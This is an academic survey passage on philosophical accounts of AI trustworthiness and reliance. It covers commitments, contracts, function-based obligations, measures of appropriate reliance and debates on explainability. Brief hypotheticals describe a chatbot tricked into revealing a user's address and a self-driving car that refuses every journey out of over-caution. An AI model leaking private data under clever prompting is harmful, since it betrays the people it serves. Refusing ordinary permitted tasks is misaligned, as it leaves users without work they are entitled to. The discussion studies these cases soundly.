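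Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, also want a definition that explains the requirements lists. According to Choi's summary in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, they object that the lists name the right properties but do not explain why those properties make a system trustworthy. A list could sort every familiar system correctly and still leave unclear why it includes explainability or whether it should also include transparency. This matters most for unfamiliar systems, because a list drawn up for familiar ones may not show what to check.

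### Commitments

Katherine Hawley argues in *How to be trustworthy* (2019) that to be trustworthy is to avoid unfulfilled commitments. This definition leaves out most of the psychology of trustworthiness. On her account, someone who trusts a friend to do something believes that he is committed to doing it and relies on him to follow through. Someone who distrusts him also believes that he is committed but does not rely on him. If he has no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate.

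The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hawley's example of a man who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities. A colleague who relies on his leftovers has no grounds for complaint on a day when he eats everything himself. But if the two enjoy eating together, and he has told her what he is bringing tomorrow and heard how much she looks forward to it, he has probably made a commitment. She can then reasonably expect an apology if she goes hungry.

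A commitment in this sense differs from an intention. In a review of *How To Be Trustworthy*, Lewendon-Evans gives the example of a guest who accepts a party invitation and then cannot be bothered to leave the house. The guest no longer intends to go but still has the commitment. Many commitments are tacit and arise from conventions and mutual expectations.

Motives do not matter either. Suppose an honest campaigner is trying to have a man jailed for terrible crimes he committed. She wishes him ill and he cannot rely on her help, but he has no grounds to distrust her, because she is open about what she is doing. A swindler, by contrast, may bear his victims no ill will and still deserve distrust.

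However, competence matters a great deal. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a very nice person who cannot say no, takes on too much and misses her deadlines, and another who overestimates his own skills. Neither is dishonest, but both are untrustworthy. She thinks many people fail in these ways much more often than by deliberate deceit. This part of her account fits AI well. A chatbot that answers questions about an obscure drug as confidently as questions about aspirin resembles the man who overestimates his skills, and it can be untrustworthy in this way without lying.

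To apply Hawley's account to AI, one has to say where a system's commitments come from, since a chatbot has not taken them on as a person would, by accepting an invitation or making a promise.

### Contracts

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) adapts Hawley's idea for computer science. It defines an AI model as trustworthy to a contract C if the model is capable of maintaining C. A contract is any explicit or implicit undertaking about how the model will behave and in what circumstances. A medical model may do well on patients similar to those in its training data and badly on others, so its contract should specify which patients it covers.

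Their example of a model that is right only half the time shows that whether a model can be trusted depends heavily on how the contract is worded. It seems that nobody could trust such a model to be correct, since it is no better than a coin. But suppose an explanation reveals that such a model, used for credit scoring, is usually right about some groups of applicants and usually wrong about others. Its overall accuracy is unchanged, but a loan officer can now tell when to believe it. The model may well be able to maintain a contract to be right about the first groups, though not one to be right about everybody.

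Jacovi and Miller use the European guidelines to suggest which contracts are useful. They break each of the seven requirements into factors and match many of these with existing kinds of documentation and analysis. The contracts in the table are examples for the bank's loan software, and the last column gives some of Jacovi and Miller's matches.

| Requirement | A possible contract | Documents and methods that Jacovi and Miller suggest |
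|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A loan officer can see and overrule every score | Explanations designed around the user |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy stays above 90 per cent, even when applicants try to fool the software | Published performance figures, simulated attacks |
| Privacy and data governance | The software uses only data to which the bank has legitimate access | Datasheets that describe the data, removal of protected attributes |
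| Transparency | Every refused applicant learns which facts counted against her | Explanations of what would have changed the result |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Error rates for any two ethnic groups differ by at most two percentage points | Fairness checklists, changes to the training data that reduce bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Each score uses less than a stated amount of electricity | Analysis of how much of the model a prediction needs |
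| Accountability | An auditor can trace any score to the data and software version behind it | Factsheets on a system's origins, reports on trade-offs |

They list no document or method for some factors, including fallback plans, accessibility and making it clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.

Turning a requirement into a contract requires making it precise. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of fairness, such as equal error rates, and Jacovi and Miller point out that no solution satisfies all of them. A bank that writes a contract for fairness therefore has to say which measure it means, a choice it could avoid if it only promised "fairness".

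The definition has two weaknesses. The first is that it requires only capability. A chatbot may be capable of keeping a user's address private and still reveal it to anyone who asks cleverly enough. Jacovi and Miller leave out intention because they think that an AI system has none and that its capabilities are well defined. The assumption about capabilities was more reasonable for a model that sorts X-rays than it is for a chatbot. A steady disposition to keep the contract would be a better requirement, and it need not involve intention.

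The other weakness is that the definition does not distinguish good contracts from bad ones. Spyware that reliably sends a phone owner's messages to her ex-husband is trustworthy to the contract under which he bought it. Jacovi and Miller avoid such cases by taking their contracts from the European list, but they then cannot use the contracts to justify the list. The list also includes items that software could not maintain as contracts. Only the bank can compensate an applicant it wrongly refused, and Jacovi and Miller themselves prefer the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer.

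### The tumour detector that follows its design

Simion and Kelp consider a simpler way of applying Hawley's account to AI, on which a system's commitments are whatever its designers intended it to do. They imagine two systems for diagnosing cancer, a normal one and one with a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most ordinary tumours, although it works exactly as designed. In a worse version, the designers have included a line of code that makes the system crash whenever it encounters such a tumour.

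If commitments came from the design alone, the flawed system would keep all of its commitments and be as trustworthy as the normal one, which is plainly wrong. Hawley's reply for human cases is that taking on a role commits people to taking on further commitments. For example, a new doctor who never promised to check for allergies is still committed to doing so. By analogy, a cancer detector would be committed to finding ordinary tumours because of the kind of system it is. Simion and Kelp answer that individual products and models have design plans but cancer detectors in general do not, so the extra commitment has no source.

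Their answer works only if all of a system's commitments must come from a design. A hospital that installs the detector in its radiology department gives it a function that includes finding ordinary tumours, regardless of its design. The commitment would then be the hospital's, and a patient would probably look to the hospital for it anyway.

Jacovi and Miller's definition correctly implies that the flawed detector is trustworthy to the contract "find the tumours in the specification" but not to the contract "find the tumours that any radiologist would find". Patients would assume the second contract, and Jacovi and Miller advise developers to make contracts explicit to prevent such misunderstandings. But their definition does not explain why the second contract is the one that matters.

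Simion and Kelp's other objection to Hawley concerns a self-driving car that accepts no commitments. When its passenger asks it to go to City Hall, it won't agree to. The car has no unfulfilled commitments, so Hawley's account seems to make it perfectly trustworthy, and more trustworthy than a car that accepts the journey and occasionally fails. Years earlier, Hawley had described a person like this, who always hedges, offers only to *try* to meet the deadline and never volunteers information for fear of being wrong. She regarded this over-caution as a vice separate from untrustworthiness. On this view the car is useless rather than untrustworthy. That seems right for an acquaintance who never promises anything, but less so for a car, mainly because selling a car involves a commitment that it will take people places.

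### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp propose that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations. They argue that even a machine can have obligations, in a modest sense, because it has a function. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) gives the example of the human heart, which has the function of pumping blood, so there are facts about how it should work. We can say that a heart beating at the wrong rate is malfunctioning without supposing that it has motives.

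An artefact can acquire a function in two ways. Its *design function* is what its designers intended it to do, even if it fails to do it. It has an *etiological function* if earlier things of the same type did something beneficial that helps to explain why things of that type still exist. A kitchen knife normally has both functions, since its designer meant it to cut and people still make knives because knives have cut well.

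Where the two conflict, the etiological function prevails. Simion and Kelp argue that what matters most about a thing with a function is whether it reliably does what it is for. They add that designers tend to set the same priority, because when they discover a more reliable way to do the job, they use it in the next model.

On this account, the flawed tumour detector meets its design obligations but not its etiological ones, since cancer detectors continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours. The normal detector meets more of its obligations and is therefore more trustworthy. Unlike Jacovi and Miller's definition, this account specifies which standard matters, without attributing goodwill to either machine.

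The full account also explains how trustworthiness can come in degrees although people simply call things trustworthy or not:

- An AI system is *maximally* trustworthy to do a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligation to do it.
- The closer a system comes to that maximum, the higher its *degree* of trustworthiness for the task.
- The sentence "this system is trustworthy" is true in a given conversation if the system comes close enough to the maximum, on the tasks that matter there, to pass a threshold set by the context.

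Context determines which tasks are relevant and how strong the disposition must be. When someone calls Ann a trustworthy physician, the tasks include diagnosing illnesses and prescribing medicines, but her patients and the people who run the hospital may have somewhat different tasks in mind. The required strength also varies, so the same tumour detector might be trustworthy in a clinic where two radiologists check every scan but not in one where nobody does. "Tall" depends on context in a similar way, since the same man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

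### Does a function create an obligation?

Choi imagines that a bioengineer creates a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles, and that she survives because she navigates well. She has something like a design function and a history of success, but surely no obligation to spend her life giving directions. Choi asks why a satnav's function would oblige it to navigate if hers does not oblige her.

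Kelp and Simion reply that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. A satnav that nobody ever installs in a car, or one in a car that nobody ever drives, breaches no obligation by failing to guide anyone. This clarifies the obligation but does not answer Choi, since the engineered navigator may be healthy and sitting in a normal car.

A better answer is that the navigator has interests and a life of her own, which a designer's plans cannot override. A satnav has neither, so nothing competes with the standard that its function sets. But this makes the obligation rather thin, since the satnav "ought" to find the right road in the sense that a heart ought to pump. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts this sense of "ought" and thinks critics should direct their objections elsewhere, because rejecting it would mean denying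 either that AI systems can have functions or that functions can set standards.

Kelp and Simion think the thin sense is enough to separate trust from reliance. They borrow Hawley's example of a man who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can *predict* that he will bring them tomorrow, but they are not entitled to demand it. Users of a properly designed AI system can do more than predict that it will work. They are entitled to expect it to, because its function sets a norm. Kelp and Simion even find it plausible that such a system could betray people. They also point out that car owners say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's that has not passed a safety test in years.

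A satnav really does differ from John's sandwiches, but when it fails, the driver's claim is against whoever made or sold it. A functional standard can show that a machine has failed, but the machine has no obligation to the driver like that of a neighbour who has taken her key to feed her cat.

### Why a loan system would owe an explanation

On Simion and Kelp's account, a property makes a system more trustworthy if the system needs it to meet its function-based obligations, so the same property can matter for one system and not for another. They apply this to explainability. A credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people whom a bank refuses a mortgage need to know why so that they can improve their credit scores. Simion and Kelp think many diagnostic systems have no such obligation to patients, because explanations are meant to produce understanding,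 and most patients would understand little of a complicated diagnosis however much anyone explained it.

This improves on a list that simply includes "transparency" for every system. But the reason they give for the credit-scoring case does not quite follow from their theory. The theory derives obligations from the designers' intentions or from whatever explains why such systems continue to exist. Banks use scoring software mainly because it predicts who will default. Applicants do need explanations, but on this theory that need creates an obligation only if the designers meant the system to meet it, or if explaining decisions has helped such systems survive, perhaps because customers avoided banks that gave no reasons.

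The philosopher Rune Nyrup has argued that fairness raises the same difficulty. A scoring system can be highly accurate overall while making many mistakes about a small minority, and those mistakes may lose the bank very little money. If such systems stay in use because of their high overall accuracy, the biased system is fulfilling its function. Simion and Kelp do say that AI should be safe and just, but only *insofar as* this is part of functioning in the way that explains its continued existence. This makes justice a requirement only where it has helped systems to survive.

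The medical example also leaves out the doctor. She can understand far more than her patient, and she has to answer his questions before he consents to an operation. She might therefore be entitled to an explanation from a diagnostic system even if her patient is not.

### General-purpose, new and harmful systems

Tumour detectors suit the functional account because they have a single function that most people agree on. Carter points out that most AI systems are not like this. A tumour detector has a *representational* function: it succeeds by representing the world accurately. AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's system for writing computer programs, succeeds by being useful. ChatGPT, as Carter described it in 2023, was optimised for fluent conversation, even where fluency conflicted with accuracy. If fluency is its function, then it does not breach its obligations when it produces a fluent falsehood,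 although its users would expect otherwise.

Kelp and Simion reply to Carter that their account primarily concerns trustworthiness for a particular task. One can extend this to a chatbot by judging it separately as a translator, a programmer and a source of medical advice. If millions of people have used a chatbot to translate letters, and this helps to explain its survival, it has acquired the function of translating even if nobody planned it. But the chatbot would answer just as readily when asked to interpret a clause in an old Scottish lease, a rare use for which it would have neither a design function nor a history. On the functional account, it would then be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy at this task.

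This case is easier to explain in terms of commitments. Hawley holds that to assert something is both to promise to speak truthfully and to keep or break that promise. If a company offers a chatbot that makes flat assertions about leases, one can reasonably treat the company as committed to their truth. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" weakens the commitment, but a company that attaches it to every answer begins to look overcautious, like a person who only ever offers to try.

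Choi raises a related problem about a future general AI that picks up new functions from its surroundings. These functions would come from neither its design nor its history, so on Simion and Kelp's account it would have no obligation to fulfil them. If it used them to help people in need, it would be doing more than it had to, and Choi thinks this should make it more trustworthy. Kelp and Simion respond by comparing two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker every week. Parents may prefer the nursery with stickers, but they have no reason to trust it more. If it instead served healthier food, they might well trust it more, but only because nurseries already have a moral and social obligation to feed children well. This response is convincing about nurseries but less help with the general AI, because Kelp and Simion do not want to derive a machine's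 obligations from moral norms.

The first system of its kind has a design but no history, so no etiological function can override a bad design. If the first cancer detector had been the flawed one, it would have met the only obligations it had. Simion and Kelp could answer that it belonged to an older type, cancer tests, which have long existed because they find cancer. That seems right in this case, but the verdict then depends on how one classifies the system. A chatbot that keeps lonely people company might be a new kind of friend, toy or advertising, and these have very different histories. A developer can state a contract for such a system on the day it is released, though showing that the system can maintain it will take longer.

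The most damaging case for the functional account is a product that survives because it is profitable, even though it harms its users. Carter's example is YouTube's recommender system, which selects videos to keep people watching and so brings in advertising revenue. Researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy theories. If every function creates obligations, a recommender that is as good as possible at keeping people watching is maximally trustworthy, which Carter considers unacceptable. If only representational functions create obligations, the recommender is no longer trustworthy, but neither is AlphaCode, which has caused no comparable harm.

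Kelp and Simion accept the first option. They say the recommender is trustworthy *when it comes to keeping people watching*, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. Moral norms govern whether and how people should use such a system, but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

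The comparison is fair, but the gang member's boss can trust him while his victims cannot. The viewer who cannot stop watching is closer to the victims' position than to the boss's, and governments call for trustworthy AI partly for the sake of people like her. An account on which the recommender is trustworthy because it serves the company does not explain what those governments are asking for.

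Nyrup instead derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that *should* govern the social practice it takes part in. A system that helps with diagnosis would inherit some, but not all, of a doctor's obligations. Kelp and Simion object that this spreads moral norms too widely, since machines have also taken over human roles in factories and nobody thinks that a welding robot has moral obligations. Nyrup could reply that a welder's role has few moral norms beyond not injuring anyone, and that a factory robot ought to meet that one. The greater difficulty is that his proposal needs a view about which practices are just, so it cannot explain the lists from function alone, which is what Simion and Kelp hoped to do.

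Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) responds differently, requiring only that the technology be reliable and the other agents involved be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine is reliable. This is a good objection, but their own answer about YouTube also leaves the moral demands to the people who use and modify the system.

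### Trustworthiness profiles

Software changes after its release, which complicates any claim about what a system has committed to or what it exists to do. If a hospital retrains its fracture detector every few months, a judgment about the January version may no longer apply in June. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes to settle such questions by using trustworthiness to decide when two AI systems are the same.

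Ferrario sorts systems into kinds by their technical function, such as predicting credit risk from an applicant's financial data. Each system has a *trustworthiness profile*, the collection of contracts it must maintain, and a *trustworthiness level*, a number that measures how well it maintains them at a given time. In a toy example, the only contract is to keep accuracy above 90 per cent. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 if it is lower. Two systems that went into service together are the same at a given time if they are of the same kind and have equal profiles and levels. A single system persists from one time to another if these conditions hold at both times and it has functioned continuously in between.

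In one of Ferrario's cases, a company sells copies of a fracture detector to two hospitals, only one of which retrains its copy carefully. Ferrario argues that once the copies' levels of trustworthiness diverge, they are no longer the same system. In another case, a company takes a chatbot into a second country and adds a contract on user safety to satisfy the regulator there. The chief executive calls the result another version of the original, but Ferrario agrees with the engineers, who call it a second system. Ferrario also counts a fitness app as a new one when a bug lowers its level of trustworthiness and engineers restore that level with a new model.

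Some of the results are hard to accept. Two parcel-sorting machines with different software count as the same system if their overall levels of trustworthiness match, even if one is more accurate and the other safer. Ferrario concedes that this will not persuade a manager who pays different maintenance bills for the two machines. Ferrario also holds that taking a watch apart and reassembling it produces a different watch. The claim that a system ceases to exist when its trustworthiness falls far enough is even stranger, because people ordinarily say that such a system has *become* less trustworthy, which implies that it still exists.

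A regulator could use the criterion without accepting the metaphysics. For example, it could rule that approval granted to a fracture detector in January covers the version retrained in June only if the contracts are the same and the detector still maintains them as well as before.

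## When relying on an AI system is justified

Even if a hospital knows exactly which contracts its fracture detector has to keep, a radiologist there still has to decide whether to rely on the detector's reading of a scan and how much to check first. She can ask these questions about reliance without knowing whether software has obligations or goodwill, since people also rely on lifts and on the tide. Some philosophers have therefore made reliance the basic notion and tried to explain trust in terms of it.

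### Trust as a property of reliance

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) traces the idea to Mariarosaria Taddeo's 2010 work on artificial agents that communicate with one another. Taddeo treated trust as a property of an underlying relation, which we can take here to be reliance, rather than as reliance plus something more. One agent relies on another more or less trustingly, just as a person walks more or less briskly. The more it trusts the other, the less effort it spends on supervision.

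Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, extend this to people as well as machines and turn it into a measure. They observe that philosophers have mostly asked whether one person trusts another and have said little about how much. Their measure rests on two axioms. First, if the trustee seems equally reliable, a trustor who monitors more trusts less. Second, if the amount of monitoring is the same, she trusts more when the stakes are higher. "Stakes" here means what she expects to gain from relying on the trustee, minus what she expects to lose. "Monitoring" means the resources she plans at the outset to use for checking the trustee's work and stepping in, so reading references before choosing someone does not count.

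The stakes are:

S(m) = p(m) × G − [1 − p(m)] × L

The level of trust is:

t(m) = exp{ ln[1 − (1 − q) × I(m)] / (1 − q) }, where I(m) = ∫₀ᵐ dx / S(x) and q > 1

In these formulas, exp and ln are the exponential function and the natural logarithm, and the other symbols have the following meanings:

- *m* is the amount of money that the trustor plans to spend on monitoring, and *x* runs through every amount from 0 to *m*.
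- *p(m)* is her own estimate of the probability that the trustee will succeed if she spends *m*.
- *G* is what she thinks she will gain if the trustee succeeds, and *L* what she thinks she will lose if the trustee fails.
- *S(m)* is the stakes, which must be positive.
- *I(m)* adds up 1/*S(x)* over all the levels of monitoring from 0 to *m*.
- *q* is a number that controls how fast trust falls as monitoring rises. A higher *q* means a slower fall.
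- *t(m)* is the level of trust. It is 1 when there is no monitoring and approaches 0 as monitoring grows without limit.

When *q* is 2, the second formula shrinks to t(m) = 1 / [1 + I(m)].

Loi and colleagues describe Claire, a chief executive who relies on her staff to finish a project. She expects to gain $150,000 if they succeed and lose $100,000 if they fail. Without supervision she would put their chances at 60 per cent, and she thinks each $1,000 of supervision adds 0.4 percentage points. She plans to spend $65,000 on it, which brings her confidence to 86 per cent and the stakes to $115,000. With *q* set to 2, her level of trust is 0.55. It would be 0.68 if she planned to spend only $30,000, or 0.62 if she spent $65,000 but her initial confidence was 70 per cent. So a manager can be very confident of success and still not trust her staff much, because much of her confidence comes from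 her own supervision.

The measure gives an odd result when there is no monitoring. I(0) is always zero, so trust is 1 whenever the stakes are positive. If Claire gave her staff a 41 per cent chance and left them alone, she would count as trusting them fully. Loi and colleagues do want to allow for high trust in someone who does not seem very trustworthy, if circumstances favour leaving him alone. They point out that an assistant who forgets every correction may not be worth correcting. But they also hold that low expectations reduce trust, and without monitoring those expectations have no effect on the formula's result. This matters for AI because many people who use a chatbot have no practical way of checking its answers. The fact that they don't check is weak evidence of how much they trust it, and even weaker evidence of whether it deserves trust.

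### The doctor who checks everything

Ferrario starts from three things people want when they rely on an AI system. They want their reliance to be *appropriate*, which means following the system when it is right and their own judgement when the system is wrong. They want it to be *efficient*, so that they don't waste time or effort. They also want it to be *calibrated*, which means relying on the system because of what it can actually do. On this account, trust measures how efficient appropriate reliance is.

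His example is Bob, a lung specialist in a busy hospital who uses an AI system to tell whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob relies on it appropriately, accepting its correct readings and rejecting its mistakes. But he keeps checking the system's documentation against the latest research, and he interrupts colleagues on their rounds to ask for second opinions. He has also had a data engineer build him an interface that shows when the system was last retrained. When the other lung specialists tease him, Bob answers that "you can never be too sure", but they rely on the system just as appropriately with far less trouble.

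Bob and his colleagues reach equally good decisions, so appropriateness cannot distinguish them. Ferrario says that Bob trusts the system less, and most people would agree. Bob can come to trust it more without checking it less. Hospital rules may require him to carry out certain checks on every scan, but his trust can still rise if he becomes more confident in the system.

The claim that trust measures efficiency holds only where extra checking achieves nothing. That is true in Bob's case but not in Claire's, where each dollar she spends on supervision raises her expected gain by exactly one dollar. She therefore expects to end up $50,000 ahead whether she spends nothing on supervision or $65,000. Both plans are equally efficient, yet her level of trust is 1 on the first and 0.55 on the second. If each dollar of supervision brought in two, the efficient choice would be to supervise more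 and so to trust less. The same applies to a radiologist who regularly catches a tumour by looking at a scan for five more minutes.

Calibration addresses a different failing, reliance that is appropriate only by luck. Suppose one of Bob's colleagues accepts the system's readings because she likes the look of the screen, and happens to reject only the wrong ones. Her reliance is appropriate and very efficient, but she would rely just as readily on a worse system with the same screen. For Ferrario, a system is trustworthy if it has capabilities, such as accuracy, safety, robustness, fairness and transparency, that give people reason to rely on it with a high level of trust. Reliance is calibrated when those capabilities, correctly assessed, cause it. Bob's interface can help him calibrate his reliance. Using it takes effort now, which lowers his trust, but what he learns from it may justify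 less checking later.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, devised the measures that Ferrario draws on. A person first answers a question alone, then sees the AI system's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers leave out every case in which the advice matches her first answer, because nobody can tell then whether she relied on the system or on herself. That leaves two measures:

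- *Relative AI reliance* looks at the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is the share of them in which she switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* looks at the cases in which she was right at first and the system was wrong. It is the share of them in which she keeps her right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1. The table shows 100 invented cases in which a doctor decides whether an X-ray shows pneumonia.

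| Doctor's first answer | System's advice | Cases | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 88 | Keeps her answer | 88 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Switches in 2, keeps her answer in 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Switches in 3, keeps her answer in 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 2 out of 6, or 0.33, and her relative self-reliance is 1 out of 4, or 0.25. Both are poor, although 91 of her 100 final answers were right, 88 of them in easy cases. In the ten cases where she and the system disagreed, she ended up right in three, fewer than the five or so she could expect from tossing a coin. On her own she would have been right 92 times, and the system was right 94 times, so the two together did worse than either alone.

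A cruder measure, such as how often the doctor's final answer agrees with correct advice, would have missed the problem. She agrees in 90 cases out of 94, or 96 per cent, but in 88 of them she had already reached the same answer before seeing the advice. Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, also insist on distinguishing people's reliance from the quality of their decisions.

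Describing reliance takes two numbers because either one is easy to maximise alone. A doctor who always followed the system's advice would score 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. How high the scores must be depends on the task. Schemmer and colleagues propose calling reliance appropriate when the person and the system together outperform either one alone. To meet that standard, the doctor in the invented example would need at least 95 right answers, which means settling at least seven of the ten disagreements correctly.

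They tested the measures in an online experiment with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the system's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from about 30 to 39 per cent, while relative self-reliance stayed at around 70 per cent. Participants who saw the highlights were therefore better at accepting good advice, without accepting more bad advice. Reported trust in the system hardly differed between the groups, at 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change.

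The improvement was small, and even with the highlighting, participants were not significantly more accurate than they had been on their own. The test was also unusual because the researchers chose reviews so that the system was right on exactly half of them, although it was normally right 86 per cent of the time. Participants who suspected that its advice was no better than chance may therefore have had good reason to be reluctant to follow it.

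A low score is not necessarily the person's fault. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to spot, from random errors, which do not. If all of a system's errors are random, the best policy is to follow either the person's judgment or the system's, whichever is more accurate on average. A doctor who follows this policy with a system more accurate than she is will score 0 for self-reliance, even though she made the right choice.

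### Seeing inside or looking at the indicators

The measures also depend on knowing the right answers, and a doctor who already had them would not need the system. When she decides, she can only ask whether she has good grounds to think it reliable. This is hard to judge when the system is opaque, meaning that nobody can follow how it gets from input to output. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) compares two sources of such grounds.

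Transparency can help justify relying on an AI system. Someone may know how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, or what happened during a particular run. No one can fully know these things about a large neural network, but some methods provide partial knowledge by measuring how much each input affects the output. Durán and Pozzi describe a model that sorts people by income and puts a 23-year-old man from Vietnam in the low-income group. This is surprising because he has $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes on record. A report on the inputs shows that the result came mainly from his marital status, relationships and education, although one might have suspected that his origins counted against him.

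The report is useful to anyone worried about discrimination, but it does not show that the classification is correct, and the man may well have a good income. Durán and Pozzi make the same point about a system that classifies a mole as melanoma because it is large and asymmetrical. Someone can know which features led to that result without knowing whether it is right or understanding why those features indicate cancer.

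Using a tool to explain a model also creates a regress. The tool is usually another piece of software, which may itself be biased or leave out something important. We would need a second tool to check it, and a third to check the second. In practice, people can stop the regress by testing the tool on simple models they already understand, and relying on it elsewhere if it explains those correctly. But they would then be relying on the tool because of its record, not because they had looked inside it.

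The other source of grounds, *computational reliabilism*, makes this kind of evidence central. Its advocates hold that a belief is better justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can see how the process works. They count an algorithm as reliable if it gives scientifically valuable results more often than not, and they look for three kinds of indicator:

- Technical performance covers how accurate and robust the system is, how its makers collected and handled the data, and whether the methods used to test it suit its purpose.
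- Scientific practice covers how well the system draws on established theories and findings. A medical system might learn from reputable journals, for example.
- Social scrutiny covers what happens when other researchers, regulators and users examine the results, argue about them and try to repeat them.

Durán and Pozzi illustrate the last two with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that draws on the scientific literature. It identified an existing drug, baricitinib, as a promising treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. Nobody had to examine the system's inner workings to find this risk. The dispute made the suggestion more credible for the remaining patients, because the suggestion had survived criticism from people with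 no stake in it.

Computational reliabilism has its own difficulties. A cancer detector that is right about nearly everyone still counts as reliable after it misses a patient's tumour, and Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors are entitled to go on using it as before. The standard of reliability also has to rise with the harm a mistake would do. Being right "more often than not" might be enough for suggesting molecules that a laboratory will test anyway, but it is far too low a bar for diagnosing cancer. And if only two or three indicators of reliability are available, they will dominate the verdict, which Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few". A hospital that has only the maker's accuracy figures is in this position, however impressive the figures are.

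Computational reliabilism still seems the more promising approach for an opaque system, because its indicators come from different sources and can correct one another. It is also compatible with transparency. If an explanation reveals that an X-ray model has been relying on the hospital's label in the corner of the image, reliabilists should treat that as strong evidence that the model is unreliable.

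### Whether a good record is enough

In *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), the philosopher Sam Baron argues that people can appropriately trust a system that nobody can explain. He accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but he thinks these are the wrong kinds to have in AI, and that the right kinds do not require it. Trust between people, for instance, involves expecting a moral response, which Baron thinks an AI system is not clearly able to give.

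Baron explained the argument about reliance in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Philosopher's Zone. Researchers can measure how accurate a diagnostic system is, and whether it stays accurate in Australia as well as in America, by comparing its output with the facts, without examining how it works. He then imagines that someone finds an alien device in a field and discovers that it is very good at suggesting recipes she will like. After using it for long enough, she can reasonably rely on it, even if its workings are impossible to explain in principle. An explanation would make it easier for her to rely on the device, but it is not required.

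Ning Fan replied that an AI system's opacity makes it an inappropriate object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron and argues that the case for trusting an unexplainable system on a sound inductive basis is stronger than Fan allows. Much therefore depends on what makes an inductive basis sound. Duede (2022) argues that past reliability alone cannot justify scientists in relying on deep learning, and that neither the record of deep learning in general nor a particular model's performance on new data is enough.

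The recipe device is a very favourable case for Baron because its owner tests it every time she eats, a failure spoils only one dinner, and her tastes change slowly. None of this holds for a system that advises on parole. If it recommends keeping a man in prison, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended, so its record lacks the cases in which it may have been too harsh. A record also supports predictions only about cases that resemble past ones in relevant ways, and a user who doesn't know how a system works may not know which ways are relevant. For example, a new X-ray machine might make no difference to a model that reads lung X-rays, or it might make the model useless.

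Baron can accept all this because he requires the record to be sufficient. He seems right that explainability is not strictly necessary. Doctors could establish that a lung model works reliably by testing it on many kinds of patients with several makes of machine, and they could keep checking it in use. But the fewer such tests there are, the more useful an explanation is, because it can reveal possible failures before they happen. Where feedback is poor, as with parole, a good record may be impossible to obtain, and then the argument does not support relying on an opaque system.

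There may also be reasons to demand explanations that have little to do with reliability. Baron himself mentions people who receive a debt notice from an Australian welfare agency that used AI to calculate what they owe. Even if the system rarely makes mistakes, telling them that the AI calculated the sum doesn't help them challenge it. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews four papers that deny that trust requires explanations, and concludes that it can still be argued that responsible AI requires them.

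A related dispute concerns who can answer for an opaque system's results. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that scientists depend on one another's work without being able to check it all. She starts from the view that this dependence requires trust, not just reliance, and that only those whom others can hold accountable are fit to be trusted. She argues that if nobody can follow how an AI system does its part of the work, no scientist can take proper responsibility for that part. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between agents but denies that opacity prevents them from taking responsibility. A laboratory head can surely vouch for a test kit whose chemistry she could not explain, if she has checked its results and will answer for them when they turn out wrong. An opaque model is a harder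 case because she cannot consult an expert who understands it, but vouching for it based on careful tests is still a recognisable way of taking responsibility.

### What happens to the moral content

People who ask for trustworthy AI usually want more than well-managed reliance. Ryan, who holds that people can rely on AI but not trust it, could accept most of Ferrario's account and ask why it mentions trust. Durán and Pozzi report a similar objection to accounts that base trust on a rational estimate of what the trustee will do. Critics say such an estimate cannot explain why people rightly feel betrayed by malice or angry at negligence. Suppose the maker of Bob's system hides a fault, and Bob misses a case of COVID-19 because of it. On Ferrario's account, Bob's reliance was inappropriate in this instance and rested on a false picture of what the system could do, but Bob would also object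 that he had been lied to.

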